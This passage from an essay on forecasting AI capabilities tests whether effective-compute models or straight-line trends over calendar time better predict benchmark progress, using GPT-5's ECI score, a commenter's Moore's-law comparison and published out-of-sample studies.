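GPT-5 doesn't fit the assumption that A grows smoothly. OpenAI very likely used less compute for its final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet GPT-5 scored much higher on the ECI. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4.5 at 137.6 points and GPT-5, released 161 days later, at 150.0.

Suppose, generously, that the two models used equal compute. GPT-5 should then have gained 2 points if efficiency doubled every year and the slope was 6.5, or 4 points if efficiency grew 8.5-fold a year and the slope was 4. It gained 12. To explain that gain, efficiency would have to have grown at least 6.7-fold at the higher slope, or 22-fold at the lower one, in just over five months.

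Extending the trend over calendar time would have come much closer to GPT-5's score. The highest score before 2025 was 142.7 points, set by OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI's trend for the best models since September 2024 rises 14 points a year, which gives 151.6 for GPT-5's release date. GPT-5 is one of the models used to fit that trend, so this isn't a real forecast. But it does suggest that GPT-5's score was quite ordinary for its release date, even though its use of compute was unusual.

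GPT-4.5 is arguably a poor starting point, because it lacked the reasoning training that OpenAI had already used in o1 and so didn't represent the company's best methods. But this means that A depends on which methods a developer chose for a particular model, as well as on the date. A forecaster would have had to know in advance that OpenAI would combine its newer methods with a smaller training run.

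Part of the apparent jump in efficiency may have been growth in compute that barely raised F. Epoch AI estimates that developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on initial training as on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling initial training compute. If initial training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, tripling post-training raises the total by only 2%. But if this improves capability as much as tripling initial training would, the model gains 7 ECI points at a slope of 6.5, and an analyst will credit almost all of that gain to better algorithms.

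Gains of this kind are cheap only while post-training uses a small part of total training compute. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute is growing 10-fold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of initial training compute to 100% in eight months, after which each further tripling would be very expensive. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth probably couldn't last much more than a year. A forecaster who extended the recent growth of A would have unknowingly assumed that this cheap source of progress would continue.

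The capability trend nevertheless continued. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 points in June 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year from GPT-5. Developers may have returned to larger training runs, as Epoch AI expected, or found further improvements in methods. Without public compute figures for these models, outsiders can't tell which.

GPT-5 was also part of a longer slowdown in the training compute of leading models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs grew 5-fold a year over this period, but some produced models that didn't clearly beat the competition, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

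By April 2024, progress had averaged 8 points a year and compute had grown 5-fold a year, which at a slope of 4 implies that efficiency had grown 1.5-fold a year. If a forecaster had known then that the compute behind leading models would grow only about 1.6-fold a year (based on a 3-fold rise in two and a half years), and had assumed that efficiency would keep growing at its old rate, they would have predicted a rise of about 3 points a year. Extending the old trend would have given 8, and the best score actually rose by 15. Accurate information about compute would have made the forecast worse, because growth in efficiency, A, sped up as growth in compute slowed.

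Counting all research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues do, removes part of the problem. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and, based on projections, $9 billion in 2025. With hardware improving by 30% a year, this implies that research compute grew about 2.3-fold.

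This still doesn't explain why progress sped up. Over the longer period Whitfill and colleagues studied, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. If the two were proportional, compute would have to grow 8-fold a year for the doubling time to fall from seven months to four. The spending figures are rough and cover only one year, but they point to slower growth. The proportional model may describe long periods well, but it seems unable to account for a sudden improvement in methods, such as reasoning training.

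### The straight-line objection

A commenter on the AI Futures Model argued that forecasters should use calendar time instead of effective compute. The commenter expected the trend in time horizons to break if investment stopped altogether or if AI began to speed up research enormously. Until then, they argued, a straight line would predict better than a model that allows for slower growth in compute.

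The commenter argued that someone who had made a similar forecast for semiconductors in 1990, by relating chip performance to investment, would have done badly. As evidence, the commenter used an AI model to plot Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, against the logarithm of the industry's revenue and investment, and the fit was poor. Cumulative investment fit notably better, but still slightly worse than the calendar year. Shifting the investment series by three years to allow for delays made no important difference.

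These fits are informal, and one would expect cumulative investment and calendar time to fit about equally well anyway. If investment grows by a constant percentage every year, its running total soon does too, so the logarithm of that total rises in a straight line over time. The two explanations then make almost identical predictions unless investment departs from its usual growth.

The commenter used data only up to 2010, around when the original form of Moore's law ended, and thought that cumulative investment would probably predict progress better after that. But the commenter's explanation was that companies invested less because progress had become harder. If so, the later data wouldn't show that lower investment caused slower progress. Forecasters have the same difficulty with AI, because good results attract money for larger training runs.

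Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a massive one would break it. This seems right, because in the scaling relation slower compute growth lowers capability growth in proportion, even when the change is small. The trend could stay straight only if something else compensated, such as developers moving compute from experiments to training or putting more effort into efficient methods.

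A moderate change in the trend may still be too small to notice. If compute growth slowed from 5-fold to 4-fold a year, ECI would rise more slowly, by about 1.5 points a year at a slope of 6.5 and by 0.9 at a slope of 4. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual models in 2026 typically extend 2 or 3 points to either side, so it could take several years to tell the new trend from the old one. For small changes in investment over a short period, the straight line is likely to be accurate enough, and it would be hard to show that the structural model is better even if its assumptions were correct.

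In reply, the commenter guessed that calendar time might work so well because some progress has to happen in sequence, and because the forces that speed it up or slow it down may roughly cancel unless one of them becomes very large. For semiconductors, better chips help engineers design the next generation, which could offset the growing difficulty of the work. The same may be true of AI, but a forecaster can't assume the balance will hold after a large change in compute.

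Another reply questioned whether chip costs are a good comparison for time horizons. The cost of making chips tends to fall as manufacturers gain experience, so cumulative production is a natural way to predict it. Time horizons measure what a single model can do after a certain amount of training, so the scale of the inputs is a more natural predictor. The semiconductor fits are therefore weak evidence about AI, though they show how easily a forecaster can find a plausible cause that predicts no better than the date.

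### Tests on later models

Checking predictions against models released later is a better test than checking how well a method fits past data. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this for predictions based on training compute and release date in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They divided 38 language models into four groups by release date and used the earlier groups to predict each later group's scores on six benchmarks.

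Some of their methods predicted benchmark scores directly. Others first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it into a benchmark score. One measure was PC-1, a statistical summary of results on several benchmarks. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, where 0.1 equals ten percentage points.

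| Method | Error using training compute | Error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Prediction through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Prediction through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the better predictor in both two-step methods, while compute was very slightly better in direct prediction. When Pimpale and colleagues tested direct prediction on all models instead of only frontier models, compute was clearly better, with an error of 0.102 compared with 0.146 for release date.

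Developers release models of very different sizes in the same month, so a model's release date doesn't indicate its size. At the frontier, though, most developers use large amounts of compute and recent methods, so the date is a proxy for both. Compute alone doesn't measure improvements in methods.

The result is suggestive at best. Few of the 38 models are frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the study provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead. The compute figures cover initial training only. The study also used the actual compute of each later model, which a real forecaster would have to predict. This should have helped the compute-based forecasts, so their poor performance at the frontier is more striking.

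Most importantly, the study compares forecasts based on date with forecasts based on training compute, F, rather than effective compute, A × F. Adding steady growth in A to the compute-based methods might have improved them considerably. As the algebra implies, their forecasts for models on the usual compute trend should then have been close to the date-based forecast. Any advantage over that forecast would have to come from models with unusually high or low compute for their date.

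The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, is a less formal test of one such model, GPT-4.5. It used eight Llama 3 models released within eight months to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. It then predicted how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, assuming GPT-4.5 had 10 times the initial training compute. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the prediction.

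That is a success for the compute slope, but it leaves the role of algorithms unclear. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than the original GPT-4. At a slope of 6.5, a tenfold increase in compute should by itself add 15 points, more than the whole gain, even though methods also improved over those two years. At a slope of 4, it should add 9.2 points, leaving about 2 for algorithms. The GPT-4 score has a wide interval and the tenfold figure is approximate, but this comparison also suggests that 6.5 is too high.

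Date-based forecasts can be wrong too. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose this date as an especially hard test because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month. Knowing how much compute developers would use probably wouldn't have helped, since the improvement came mainly from a new way of training.

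Forecasters could instead adjust their trend line when they detect a change in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the rate within two or three months. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, so forecasters who adjust their line whenever progress seems to speed up would often be reacting to noise.

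No published test appears to compare a full effective-compute forecast with a line through past scores. A fair comparison would estimate k and a using only models released before some cutoff, supply the actual training compute of later models, and check both methods on models that used much more or much less compute than was usual when they were released. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release dates partly because developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models. The missing data would also make this test hard to run on recent models.
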